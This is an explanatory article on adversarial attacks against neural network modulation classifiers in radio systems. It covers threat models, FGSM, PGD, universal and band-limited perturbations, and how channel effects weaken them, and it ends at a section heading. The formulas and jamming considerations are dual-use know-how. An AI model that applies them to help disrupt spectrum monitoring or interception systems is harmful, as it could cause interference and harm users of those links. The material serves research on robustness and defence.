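# Adversarial robustness and interpretability of neural modulation classifiers in radio systems

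## What does a neural modulation classifier do, and who would attack it?

A modulation classifier is a program that identifies how a transmitter put information onto a radio wave, using only the received signal. Engineers call this task automatic modulation classification (AMC) or automatic modulation recognition (AMR). For decades they solved it with statistical tests and hand-designed measurements. Since the mid-2010s, most research has turned to neural networks, which learn their parameters from many labelled examples and can take a receiver's raw output as input.

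An attacker can often make a neural network give a wrong answer by adding a weak, deliberately shaped signal to its input, an effect already familiar from image recognition. A classifier's adversarial robustness is its ability to stay correct under such interference, and its interpretability is the extent to which people can find out why it gave a particular answer. Radio complicates both, because the attacker's signal usually has to travel through the air and the wave under attack also has to carry a message.

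### Modulation, samples and noise

A transmitter sends a regular wave, the carrier, and conveys data by changing its amplitude, phase or frequency. Digital schemes make these changes in steps called symbols. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) has two symbols, the unshifted wave and the wave shifted by half a cycle, so each symbol carries one bit. 16QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation with sixteen symbols) combines several amplitudes with several phases and carries four bits per symbol. A survey by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, lists uses of phase-shift keying in satellite links, Wi-Fi and 3G and 4G networks, and of QAM in 4G and 5G.

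The receiver records the wave as IQ samples. Each sample is a pair of numbers, in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q), which give the wave's amplitude and phase at one moment. When I is plotted against Q, ideal BPSK symbols fall on two points and ideal 16QAM symbols on a four-by-four grid. If both schemes transmit with an average power of 1, the two BPSK points are 2 units apart and neighbouring 16QAM points only about 0.63. Noise scatters the received points around their ideal positions, so 16QAM needs a much cleaner signal than BPSK.

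Engineers measure how clean a signal is by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels. A power ratio R equals 10·log₁₀R decibels, so 0 dB means equal powers, 10 dB means the signal has ten times the noise's power, and −20 dB means it has a hundredth. They measure harm to the message by the bit error rate (BER), the share of transmitted bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly. At an SNR of 10 dB per symbol, in ordinary random noise and without error correction, a BPSK receiver gets about four bits in a million wrong, while a 16QAM receiver gets about six in a hundred wrong.

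The corresponding measure for attacks is the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the power of the attacker's added signal divided by the power of the wanted signal. A PSR of −10 dB means the added signal has a tenth of the wanted signal's power. Some papers use the inverse ratio, which gives +10 dB for the same attack.

SNR figures from different papers are not always comparable. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine learning on radio signals, shows two signals that both have an SNR of 0 dB, but one has far more samples per symbol. Filtering removes much of the noise from that signal, so accuracy "at 0 dB" can refer to an easy problem or a hard one.

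### From antenna to class label

By the time a signal reaches the antenna, its path has already changed it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition*, write the received signal as

r(t) = (h ∗ s)(t) · exp(j(2πΔf·t + θ)) + n(t)

where s is the transmitted signal and n is noise. The channel h produces echoes that smear one symbol into the next. Δf is the small mismatch between the two radios' oscillators, which makes the plotted points rotate slowly, and θ is a fixed rotation.

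The receiver first detects a transmission and isolates it in time and frequency. It then stores N samples as a table with two rows, one for I and one for Q. The network passes this table through successive layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each modulation on its list, and the modulation with the highest score is the answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct label scores badly. A signal whose modulation is not on the list still receives one of the listed labels, unless the designer adds an "unknown" option.

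The older methods start from theory. A likelihood-based classifier computes how probable the recorded samples would be under each candidate modulation. Since the echoes, offsets and noise level are unknown, it either averages over their possible values or uses the values that fit best. The averaging version is the best possible classifier if its model of the channel is right. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI for Wireless Waveform Recognition*, that it is also slow and degrades badly when the model is wrong.

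Feature-based classifiers compute a few statistics that differ between modulations and apply a simple rule to them. One common statistic is a fourth-order cumulant, C₄₂ = E|x|⁴ − |E(x²)|² − 2(E|x|²)², where x is a sample and E is an average. At unit power, it is −2 for BPSK and −0.68 for 16QAM, and Gaussian noise contributes zero, so a threshold between the two values separates the schemes. But the value for 64QAM is −0.62, which is hard to distinguish from 16QAM in a short recording. An expert may have to devise a new statistic for each new modulation.

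A neural classifier learns from training data instead of relying on a channel model and statistics chosen by an expert. Zhao and colleagues trace this approach to O'Shea and colleagues, who first fed raw IQ samples to a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along its input. The drawback is that nobody has specified what the network measures, so it may rely on the geometry of the symbols or on some accident of how the training signals were produced.

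### The benchmark data and the scores

Two datasets dominate the field. RML2016.10a holds 220,000 signals of 128 samples each, covering 11 modulations at 20 SNR levels from −20 to 18 dB, with 1,000 signals for each combination of modulation and SNR. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) lists the modulations: BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16QAM, 64QAM, PAM4, GFSK, CPFSK and three analogue schemes (two forms of AM, and wideband FM). The signals come from GNU Radio, a free software toolkit. According to *HFEMCNet* (2026), the digital signals carry text by Shakespeare and the analogue signals carry audio recordings. RML2018.01A is larger, with more than 2.5 million signals of 1,024 samples each, 24 modulations and SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. Random guessing would score about 9% on the first dataset and 4% on the second.

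Recent classifiers average somewhere above 60% accuracy on both RML2016.10a and RML2018.01A. MoEformer, the network that Wang and colleagues built, reaches 63.74% on the first and 64.22% on the second. GAMC, described in *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026), reaches 66.1% on RML2016.10a. These averages combine results at very different signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs). From −20 to −2 dB, GAMC scores 43.41% and the next best method scores 36.86%. Since the dataset has the same number of signals at each SNR, GAMC's average from 0 to 18 dB must be close to 89%. Huang and colleagues ran eight established networks ten times each on RML2016.10a, and the best result at any SNR was 91.59%, at 12 dB.

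The data is part of the reason scores stay below 100% even on clean signals. At 0 dB, Huang and colleagues found that every network confused 16QAM with 64QAM, whose grids overlap. Nearly every network also labelled wideband FM as AM, which they attribute to pauses in the speech that both kinds of signal carry. For noisy signals, nobody knows how much accuracy could still improve. Zhao and colleagues complain that papers on neural classifiers compare them with one another and almost never with the likelihood-based optimum. A score of 43% could therefore reflect a weak network or be close to the best achievable on such signals.

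The same survey lists ways the benchmark signals differ from real ones. Their echoes follow a simplified model, and their oscillator offsets are zero or stay within a narrow range. Their pulse shapes are ideal, whereas each manufacturer's filters shape real pulses differently. The benchmarks contain 11 or 24 waveform types, while real spectrum holds hundreds of variants, and their recordings have fixed lengths, unlike real ones. Their SNR labels are exact, but a receiver in the field has to estimate its SNR. The benchmarks also lack attackers. In *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning*, Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues (2020) noted a shortage of datasets that include intelligent jammers, and warned that researchers were choosing problems, above all modulation recognition, to suit the available data.

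Zhao and colleagues cite several earlier over-the-air studies that document a gap between simulated and real signals. In *CorteXforge*, Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (October 2026) trained a convolutional network on RML2018.01A, where its accuracy averaged 61.4% and exceeded 90% at high SNR. On nearly three million recordings of the same 24 modulations, sent between real radios in a shielded room, its accuracy fell to 23.2%. Accuracy also did not rise steadily with SNR, which suggests that noise was not the main problem. The experiment used one network and one room, and it does not separate the effect of the hardware from that of the propagation. Training on over-the-air recordings closes much of the gap. A network trained this way by O'Shea and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, reached about 95.6% accuracy on such signals at high SNR.

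Sources disagree about what RML2018.01A contains. Joly and colleagues class it as synthetic, but an older page by DeepSig, the company that publishes both datasets, describes it as a mixture of simulated signals and over-the-air recordings. DeepSig's current site offers the datasets "for historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to make new ones from real data. That advice is still relevant to most results on attacks and defences, because a network that has learned the peculiarities of a simulator may be vulnerable to attack, or robust, for reasons that do not apply to a working receiver.

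### Who relies on the answer

Spectrum sharing is the civil use that papers mention most. A cognitive radio, which senses its surroundings and adapts to them, may use a licensed band while the licence holder is silent, and the modulation helps it tell whose signal it is receiving. It may transmit over the licence holder if it mistakes that signal for someone else's, and it leaves usable spectrum empty if it makes the opposite mistake. A dishonest competitor could profit from the second mistake by imitating the licence holder so that other radios leave the band.

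Regulators and network operators monitor the spectrum to find interference and faults, which Huang and colleagues single out as important for ground-to-air radio in civil aviation. When two incompatible signals collide, neither gets through, but the band still registers as occupied. Comparing modulations helps to trace the source of the interference, so if the classifier gives a wrong label, investigators look for the wrong kind of transmitter while the interference continues.

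In signals intelligence, the classifier helps an eavesdropper intercept a signal. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Hameed, György and Gündüz, 2019) divides interception into four steps: tuning to the frequency, detecting the signal, extracting its features (including the modulation), and demodulating it into bits. Misidentifying the modulation probably spoils the demodulation, and it also rules out jamming techniques tailored to the modulation. Zhao and colleagues put the usual limit for recognising a threat in electronic warfare below one millisecond, compared with roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds for a cognitive radio, which leaves little time to recheck the result.

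A fourth proposal is for ordinary links, where transmitters that switch modulation as conditions change normally use some capacity to tell the receiver which scheme comes next. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G*, suggest that a receiver with a classifier could identify the scheme without being told. A wrong label would then immediately corrupt the user's own data.

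These are qualitative descriptions of harm. A classifier's errors cause harm only through what the radio does next, which differs from one system to another.

There is less evidence of deployment than the volume of research would suggest. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that modulation classification "has been deployed in real-world products", but named no product or operator. Sagduyu and colleagues mention a version that ran on an Android smartphone, which is better evidence of feasibility than of use. On its site, DeepSig refers to its product OmniSIG and recommends against using the old datasets with it. Military users have obvious reasons not to publish. Huang and colleagues observed in July 2026 that most reported accuracy still comes from simulated signals.

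### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) adapted a threat model from computer vision to radio. The threat model covers evasion attacks, which alter a signal so that a trained classifier misclassifies it, and sorts them by the attacker's aim, knowledge and position.

The mildest attack lowers the classifier's confidence without changing its answer. An untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong label, which may be enough for someone trying to thwart an eavesdropper. A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular label, as when someone wants a cognitive radio to mistake them for the licence holder. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the pair of modulations, because engineers designed modulations in families. Wong and colleagues cite experiments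 in which changing a signal's label to another in the same family took less power than changing it to one in a different family, for example from a digital scheme to an analogue one.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker has every parameter of the network and can compute directly which small change to the input raises the loss fastest. A weaker attacker may have the training data or the network's design but not its parameters, or may only be able to submit signals and observe the response. An attacker without the parameters can train a substitute classifier, design a perturbation against it, and hope the perturbation also works on the real one. "Black-box" covers all of these weaker positions, but authors use the term differently, so two black-box success rates may not be comparable. Flowers and colleagues include an attacker who holds the complete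 training set, while Wong and colleagues mean one who knows almost nothing.

The third axis, position, is where radio departs furthest from image recognition.

In a direct-access attack, the attacker adds the perturbation at the classifier's input, after the antenna and all the receiver's processing. The attacker knows exactly what samples have arrived, nothing distorts the added signal, and the perturbation doesn't affect the intended receiver. The attack requires breaking into the classifier's receiving equipment. Flowers and colleagues consider it useful for finding a classifier's worst-case weakness but less realistic as a threat.

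In a self-protect attack, the attacker perturbs its own transmission to fool an eavesdropper's classifier. The attacker can align the perturbation precisely with the transmitted symbols, but cannot know what noise and distortion the channel will add on the way to the eavesdropper. The perturbation also reaches the intended receiver.

In a cover attack, the perturbation comes from a separate transmitter and meets the wanted signal only at the receiver under attack. One such transmitter could shield several small devices that lack the power to protect themselves. It shares no clock with them, so its perturbation has to work at any time shift between the two signals. If the eavesdropper and the intended receiver lie in different directions, a directional antenna aimed at the eavesdropper can spare the intended receiver most of the interference.

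The threat model leaves out some related attacks, such as spoofing and backdoors. In spoofing, the attacker transmits a signal that passes for a legitimate transmitter's. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a hidden rule in the network during training.

In much of this literature, the "attacker" is the party being spied on. Flowers and colleagues use "adversary" for a transmitter that wants to escape an eavesdropper, and say they take no side on whether their work should harden the eavesdropper or help the transmitter. Hameed and colleagues side with the transmitter, which perturbs its own symbols so that an intruder misreads the modulation, and they call this a defence. The mathematics can be the same for a hostile jammer who wants a spectrum monitor to fail.

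The two cases differ because a self-protecting transmitter has to keep its own bit error rate (BER) low. The perturbation uses part of the transmitter's fixed power budget, about an eleventh at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB. A receiver that does not account for the perturbation treats it as noise, so even on an otherwise perfect channel the signal is only 10 dB above the disturbance. If the perturbation does as much harm as random noise of the same power, BPSK is barely affected, but 16QAM gets about six bits in a hundred wrong before error correction. A jammer has no message of its own to preserve, which is why Hameed and colleagues call the hostile version of the problem much easier.

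## How does a weak added signal change the classifier's answer?

A white-box attack is simplest to calculate in the direct-access setting, which leaves out the radio channel. The experiments that established the weakness used this setting.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Take a recording of 128 IQ samples and write its 256 numbers as a vector x. Write the loss that training lowers as L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a perturbation r that raises the same loss:

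maximise L(θ, x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r. Its square is the perturbation's energy, so ε acts as a power limit. Image researchers set their limit so that a person wouldn't notice the change. That test makes little sense for radio. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) proposed comparing the perturbation's power with that of the signal, which gives the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), or with that of the noise.

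The loss of a deep network is too complicated for an exact solution, but over a short distance it is close to a straight line:

L(θ, x + r, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + r·g

The vector g is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each entry of x increases. Training software already computes gradients for the parameters and can compute g in the same way. Among all perturbations of length ε, the product r·g is largest when r points in the same direction as g, so the fast gradient method uses r = ε·g/‖g‖₂. To obtain a specific wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and steps in the direction that lowers it.

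A common variant, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), limits how much each entry can change instead of limiting the total energy. Its solution is r = ε·sign(g), which moves every entry up or down by ε.

Suppose a transmitter uses 8 samples per symbol and each symbol has an energy of 1. FGSM changes both I and Q by ε, which adds an energy of 2ε² per sample, or 16ε² per symbol. For a PSR of −10 dB, the energy added per symbol must equal 0.1, so ε = √(0.1/16), or about 0.079. The signal's I and Q values have a root-mean-square of 0.25, so the perturbation shifts each of them by about a third of its typical size. At an SNR of 10 dB, the noise also has a tenth of the signal's power, so the perturbation is as strong as the noise already in the recording. Sadeghi and Larsson regard this level as close to imperceptible.

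The perturbation can reduce the correct label's margin over its nearest rival much more than random noise of the same power. Suppose that changing any one of the 256 entries by 1 changes the margin by 0.05, upwards for some entries and downwards for others. The perturbation changes every entry by 0.079 in the harmful direction, which cuts the margin by 256 × 0.079 × 0.05, or about 1.01. Random noise of the same power pushes some entries in the harmful direction and others in the helpful one, so most of the effects cancel and the typical change is only √256 × 0.079 × 0.05, or about 0.06. The perturbation's effect is 16 times as large, so noise would need 256 times as much power (24 dB more) to move the margin as far.

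### One gradient step in practice

The measured advantage over noise is smaller. Flowers and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on RML2016.10a, then attacked it with FGSM, adding no noise to the attacked signals. At a PSR of −10 dB, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, or about six times as much, to lower accuracy equally. Even at a PSR of −30 dB, FGSM lowered accuracy more than noise of the same power did.

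The difference between 24 dB and 8 dB probably has two causes. A shift of a third of the signal's amplitude goes well beyond the region where the loss is nearly linear, so much of the single step may be wasted. Strong noise also masks the signal, which the linear calculation doesn't account for.

Flowers and colleagues also followed individual signals as the attack grew stronger. One BPSK signal kept its correct label until the PSR rose to around −15 dB, whereas one 16QAM signal lost its label at around −30 dB, when the attack had about a thirtieth of the power. The BPSK signal's wrong labels belonged to the same broad family, the schemes whose symbols are points in the IQ plane. Attacks can also make a classifier choose a label from a different family. The 2025 paper *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* shows a classifier mistaking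 a wideband FM signal for 64QAM under attack.

More power did not always help the attacker. At the strongest settings, the network scored 64QAM only slightly higher than the correct 16QAM. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original signal, and a long step in that direction can overshoot the region where the wrong label scores highest.

### Why longer recordings can be more fragile

Giving a classifier more samples usually raises its accuracy. Flowers and colleagues tested whether this holds under attack by training three versions of their network on five modulations, with inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The 512-sample network was the most accurate on clean signals. The 256-sample network overtook it once the PSR exceeded −55 dB, a level at which the attacker's signal has only about three millionths of the wanted signal's power. Above −15 dB the order reversed completely, and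 the 128-sample network was the most accurate.

The margin example suggests why. At a fixed PSR, each additional sample gives the attacker two more numbers to shift by the same amount. The advantage of a coordinated perturbation over noise grows with the square root of the number of entries, from 16 for 128 samples to 32 for 512. But length alone does not make a classifier fragile. If a network simply averaged its evidence over more samples, each entry would matter proportionately less, and the attacker would gain nothing. The reversal indicates that the networks in this experiment lacked this protection.

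The same argument is often used to explain why images are easy to attack. Flowers and colleagues compare their step of 0.079 with the 0.007 that was enough in a well-known attack on a photograph of a panda, which had at least 196,608 entries. They caution that the tasks differ too much to compare the two figures directly.

### Many small steps, and the smallest step that works

Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids much of the overshooting by repeating the gradient calculation:

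1. Compute the gradient at the current, already perturbed signal.
2. Move a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the total perturbation exceeds the power limit, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the permitted number of steps runs out.

The shrinking step, called the "projection", replaces r by ε·r/‖r‖₂ under an energy limit whenever ‖r‖₂ is larger than ε. PGD can follow a curved path through the space of signals, but it needs one gradient calculation per step. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) also uses a version with momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next.

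An attacker, or an engineer measuring a classifier's weakness, may instead want the weakest perturbation that changes the answer:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

Sadeghi and Larsson approximate the solution by searching over the possible labels. For each label, they compute the gradient direction towards it and use bisection to find how far to move. They test the midpoint between zero and the largest permitted step, keep the half of the interval where the label changes, and repeat until the interval is small enough. The label that needs the shortest step gives the final perturbation.

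The method was tested on VT-CNN2, a convolutional network whose developers published its code with the RML2016.10a dataset. Half the signals were used for training and half for testing. When the perturbation had the same power as the noise, VT-CNN2 misclassified every signal at all three plotted SNRs. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise power or less still reduced its accuracy considerably.

The search covers only straight lines, so it gives an upper limit on the smallest perturbation. Bisection also assumes that a label stays wrong once it has changed, and the shrinking margin of the 16QAM signal shows that this is not guaranteed. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* also uses, is more flexible. It adjusts all entries of r to keep the perturbation small while raising a wrong label's score above the correct label's.

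Random noise can undo a perturbation that only just changes the label. In one of the tests by Flowers and colleagues, noise with half the perturbation's power was enough, on average, to restore the correct label of a BPSK signal. It did not restore the correct labels of the 8PSK and 16QAM signals they examined, so adding noise is not a general remedy. Still, the BPSK result means that an attacker who has to transmit through a noisy channel will want to use more than the minimum power needed to change the label.

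### One perturbation for many signals

All these methods require the attacker to know the signal before it arrives. An attacker with a separate jammer usually can't, because the transmitted data changes constantly. A universal perturbation removes this requirement because it is one fixed pattern that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to any signal.

Sadeghi and Larsson construct such a pattern from a sample of recordings. They compute the gradient for each recording, scale it to length 1, and call the results n₁ to n_N. They then find the direction v, also of length 1, that best matches all of them in the sense of maximising

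(n₁·v)² + (n₂·v)² + … + (n_N·v)²

The solution is the first principal component of the gradients, which standard software finds in one calculation. Multiplying v by the permitted length gives the perturbation. With 50 recordings at an SNR of 10 dB, the calculation took 0.3 seconds, while an established method from image recognition took between 20 and 31 seconds. (The squares treat v and −v alike, so an attacker may need to try both.)

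At a PSR of −10 dB, this one pattern cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by half. It reduced accuracy more than the image-recognition method did, and much more than Gaussian noise of the same power. The effect was still weaker than what the signal-specific attack achieved at noise level, as expected when a single pattern has to work on every signal.

Sadeghi and Larsson then removed two more of the attacker's advantages. They computed the universal perturbation on a substitute network, a multilayer perceptron with five hidden layers and no convolutions, and applied it to VT-CNN2. They also shifted it in time by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning. The shifted perturbation was nearly as damaging as the synchronised one computed on VT-CNN2 itself. This kind of shift arises in practice if a jammer repeats a 128-sample pattern without a pause, because a receiver that starts its 128-sample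 recording at any moment captures a circularly shifted copy.

This experiment is black-box because the attacker did not use VT-CNN2's parameters or design. But the attacker had the training data, which a real opponent would have to collect or imitate. Sadeghi and Larsson also added the perturbation directly to the samples, so the shift test covers timing but no other effects of a radio channel.

Perturbations designed for one signal tend to lose more of their effect when the attacker uses them on another network. For example, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues attacked a transformer in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025; results first published in a journal in 2023). A transformer is a network that cuts its input into patches and learns how much weight each patch should give to the others. The signals had an SNR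 of 10 dB and the perturbation a PSR of −20 dB. PGD computed on the target reduced accuracy to about 37%, and a single gradient step reduced it to about 55%. PGD computed on either of two other transformers left accuracy at about 64%. Hiding the classifier's parameters therefore weakened the attack in this test but did not stop it.

### Perturbations inside the signal's own band

Receivers normally filter out frequencies outside the intended signal's band, which helps against the simplest attacks. FGSM changes every entry by the full ε and can reverse direction from one sample to the next, so the perturbation has a box-like shape with many abrupt jumps. These jumps contain high frequencies, where the signal itself has little energy.

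Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification*, found that FGSM, PGD and universal perturbations waste between a quarter and a third of their energy outside the signal's band. Their alternative restricts the attacker to frequency components inside the band. The algorithm converts a set of components into time samples, clips the samples to a maximum size, adds them to the signal and measures the loss. It then uses the loss gradient to adjust the frequency components. After 50 rounds, about a hundredth of the perturbation's energy lay outside the band.

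When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, the in-band attack did more damage than the other three at most SNRs, though PGD was slightly stronger above 10 dB. The in-band attack was probably stronger because it searched for longer, as PGD had only 10 rounds. The band limit can't explain the difference, since PGD could have chosen nearly all the same perturbations. The in-band attack transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, which the attack's designers had held back for testing. It recovered much of its strength when they computed the perturbation on several networks, alternating between the average of three and a fourth that they had left out of the average.

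In a later experiment, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025, *Dual-Domain Constraints*) put a filter in front of ResNet18, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. They trained the network on 26 modulations with 1,024 samples per signal, and attacked signals with an SNR of 18 dB at a PSR of −20 dB. The filter passed 135 kHz of the recording's 200 kHz, matching the band the signals occupy. Their own attack applies the same filter to the gradient at every PGD step, so the perturbation grows mainly inside that band. It then keeps the perturbation only at moments that strongly influence the classifier, according to the explanation method Grad-CAM. The table gives the share of correctly classified signals whose label changed under each attack.

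| Attack | Without a filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% | 41.1% |
| PGD | 97.7% | 44.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.0% | 45.3% |
| Minimum-power attack | 92.6% | 44.1% |
| Band-limited PGD | 92.8% | 90.2% |

Without a filter, band-limited PGD changed slightly fewer labels than ordinary PGD. With a filter, limiting the band turned a modest attack into a severe one. The band-limited attack also changed about 88% to 90% of labels with three other filter designs and with somewhat wider passbands.

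FGSM's success rate fell by more than half, which is surprising because the filter lowered the attack's power relative to the signal by only 1.6 dB, or about 31%. The classifier may have been especially sensitive to frequencies outside the signal's band. Filtering may also have changed how the classifier classified the signals themselves, but Wen and colleagues give no error rate for filtered signals without an attack. They also assume that the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can infer the filter. The filter is easier to infer than the parameters, because a receiver must let the signal's whole band through to preserve the whole signal.

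### Newer networks

Changing the architecture has not removed the weakness. The strongest recent evidence on transformers comes from Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked 1,000 signals from RML2016.10a with an SNR of 10 dB, and gave the attacker full knowledge of each network. At a PSR of −10 dB, the multi-step PGD attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against an ordinary vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition, and against three existing defences. The single-step fast gradient method succeeded against the same four systems only 58% to 73% of the time. A classifier that withstands a single-step attack may therefore have no resistance to a multi-step one.

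ResNet18 was also fragile at a tenth of that power. Without a filter, every attack that Wen and colleagues tried at a PSR of −20 dB changed more than nine in ten labels. These figures don't show whether newer networks are more or less fragile than VT-CNN2, because the signals, noise levels and attack methods all differ. The two 2025 experiments also share the main limits of the early work, since the attackers knew the networks completely and the signals came from simulated datasets. Neither tested the classifiers that led the benchmarks in 2026, such as MoEformer.

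Researchers still treat the problem as open. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) calls adversarial examples a serious challenge to neural modulation classifiers and finds that the limits of adversarial training, the most common defence, are increasingly evident. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) extends the research beyond the usual single-carrier schemes, with a set of six signal types that includes OFDM, the many-carrier format used in Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G.

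## Do these attacks still work over a radio channel?

An attacker outside the receiver has to transmit the perturbation, and the air and the receiver's circuits change it before it reaches the classifier. In simulations, attacks that ignore these changes lose much of their effect, while attacks designed to account for them still lower accuracy sharply. But the attacker can't learn some of these changes without measuring the path to the receiver.

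### What lies between the attacker and the classifier

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, write the signal received under a cover attack as

r = Hₜ·x + Hₐ·δ + n

where x is the wanted signal, δ the perturbation and n the noise. Hₜ is the path from the wanted transmitter and Hₐ the path from the attacker. Each path multiplies every sample by a complex number, its gain, which changes the sample's strength and phase. In a self-protect attack, the signal and the perturbation share one path. Direct access corresponds to an Hₐ that changes nothing.

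| Effect | What it does to the perturbation | What the attacker can know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Path loss | Weakens it with distance | A rough value, if it knows where the receiver is |
| Shadowing by buildings or hills | Strengthens or weakens it by an irregular amount | The typical spread |
| Fading | Changes its strength and phase as echoes reinforce or cancel each other | The statistics, but not the actual values |
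| Noise | Masks it | The likely noise power |
| Time offset | Shifts it against the wanted signal or the start of the recording | Very little |
| Frequency offset | Rotates it steadily in the IQ plane | The range that typical oscillators produce |
| Receiver filter | Removes parts outside the signal's band | The band, which the filter has to let through |
| Amplifier distortion | Flattens peaks and spreads energy to other frequencies | Its own amplifier's behaviour |
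| Converter resolution | Rounds it to fixed steps | A plausible number of bits |

Path loss leaves the PSR of a self-protect attack unchanged, because the signal and perturbation weaken together. For a separate jammer, the PSR at the receiver depends on how far the jammer and the transmitter each are from the receiver. Kim and colleagues use a path-loss exponent of 2.7 to model urban cellular radio. If received power falls with distance raised to that exponent, doubling the jammer's distance from the receiver reduces the perturbation's received power by about 8 dB.

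The attacker can make up for path loss with more power, but not for a wrong phase. Suppose the channel rotates an entire perturbation that follows the gradient by an angle φ. In a linear approximation of the loss, its effect is multiplied by cos φ. A rotation of 60 degrees halves the effect, 90 degrees removes it, and 180 degrees reverses it, making the correct label more likely.

Timing rules out some cover attacks. At a million samples per second, a 128-sample recording lasts about an eighth of a millisecond. A jammer that waits to receive those samples and computes the classifier's gradient on them before transmitting will be too late to perturb them. To transmit in time, the jammer needs either a predictable signal or a universal perturbation prepared in advance.

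Flowers and colleagues mention filters, amplifiers and converters as obstacles but did not simulate their effect on the attack. Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that filters can greatly weaken an attack, though an attacker can avoid most of the loss by keeping the perturbation inside the signal's band. Converter resolution is probably a smaller problem, because an ideal 8-bit converter adds rounding noise about 50 dB below a full-strength signal, far below a perturbation with a PSR of −10 or −20 dB.

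### Transmitters that disguise their own signals

Flowers and colleagues tested a transmitter that perturbs its own signal to evade an eavesdropper's neural network. The transmitter had access to every parameter of that network and used the single-step FGSM attack. The simulation added noise to the signal, classified the result, and demodulated it to count bit errors. They ran ten thousand trials at each SNR.

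The transmitter did best with BPSK. At a PSR of −4 dB, recognition fell to about 0% without a visible rise in BER, but only at SNRs above 15 dB. BPSK errors are so rare at those SNRs that the experiment could have missed even a large relative increase, and the plots omit error rates below one in a million. The perturbation was also strong, with 40% of the wanted signal's power.

Random noise of that power would still have flipped about one BPSK bit in eighty, enough for the experiment to detect. The perturbation probably did less harm because FGSM limits how far it can move each sample, while random noise occasionally moves one much further. A BPSK receiver also ignores the half of the perturbation that falls on the Q axis.

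At an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −8 dB, the transmitter needed about 2 dB more power (roughly 60% more) to keep the BER it would have had without the perturbation. An eavesdropper at the same SNR still recognised BPSK about 20% of the time. Getting recognition close to zero took a PSR of −4 dB and about 4 dB more power, or two and a half times the original power. For QPSK, the transmitter also needed about 4 dB more power to push recognition below 20%.

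Perturbations cause more bit errors in schemes with more closely spaced symbols. For 8PSK, perturbations at a PSR of −8 dB or higher caused bit errors even without noise, so the transmitter would usually need error-correcting codes to get recognition below 20%. For 16QAM, PSRs of −4 and 0 dB produced BERs of about 16% and 25% without any noise, almost as high as the 19% and 29% or so that random noise of the same power would produce. In many of these conditions, the perturbation hurt the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

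Noise at the eavesdropper's receiver can make evasion less effective. As the SNR fell, the network recognised perturbed BPSK signals more often. The effect was smaller for 8PSK. For 16QAM, low-power perturbations also worked best at high SNR. Flowers and colleagues conclude that this kind of evasion is suited to use against a nearby eavesdropper with a clean recording. Against a distant one, lower transmission power or a directional antenna may work better.

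Small synchronisation errors also weakened the attack. To test frequency offsets, Flowers and colleagues used a network trained on offsets of up to 1% of the sample rate, so that the offsets alone would not reduce its accuracy. An offset of 0.1%, which rotates the signal's phase by 46 degrees over 128 samples, raised the network's accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10% at SNRs of both 10 and 20 dB.

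For the timing test, the transmitter calculated its perturbation for successive blocks of 128 samples, but the eavesdropper's recordings began somewhere inside a block. With a PSR of −12 dB, a shift of four samples (half a symbol) raised the eavesdropper's accuracy by as much as 20%. Shifts beyond eight samples weakened the attack little further. An eavesdropper can hardly avoid such offsets, so a transmitter that plans for perfect alignment will overestimate its protection. The transmitter in these tests did not allow for offsets when it designed the perturbation, and one that did would probably lose less protection.

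### Trading evasion against bit errors

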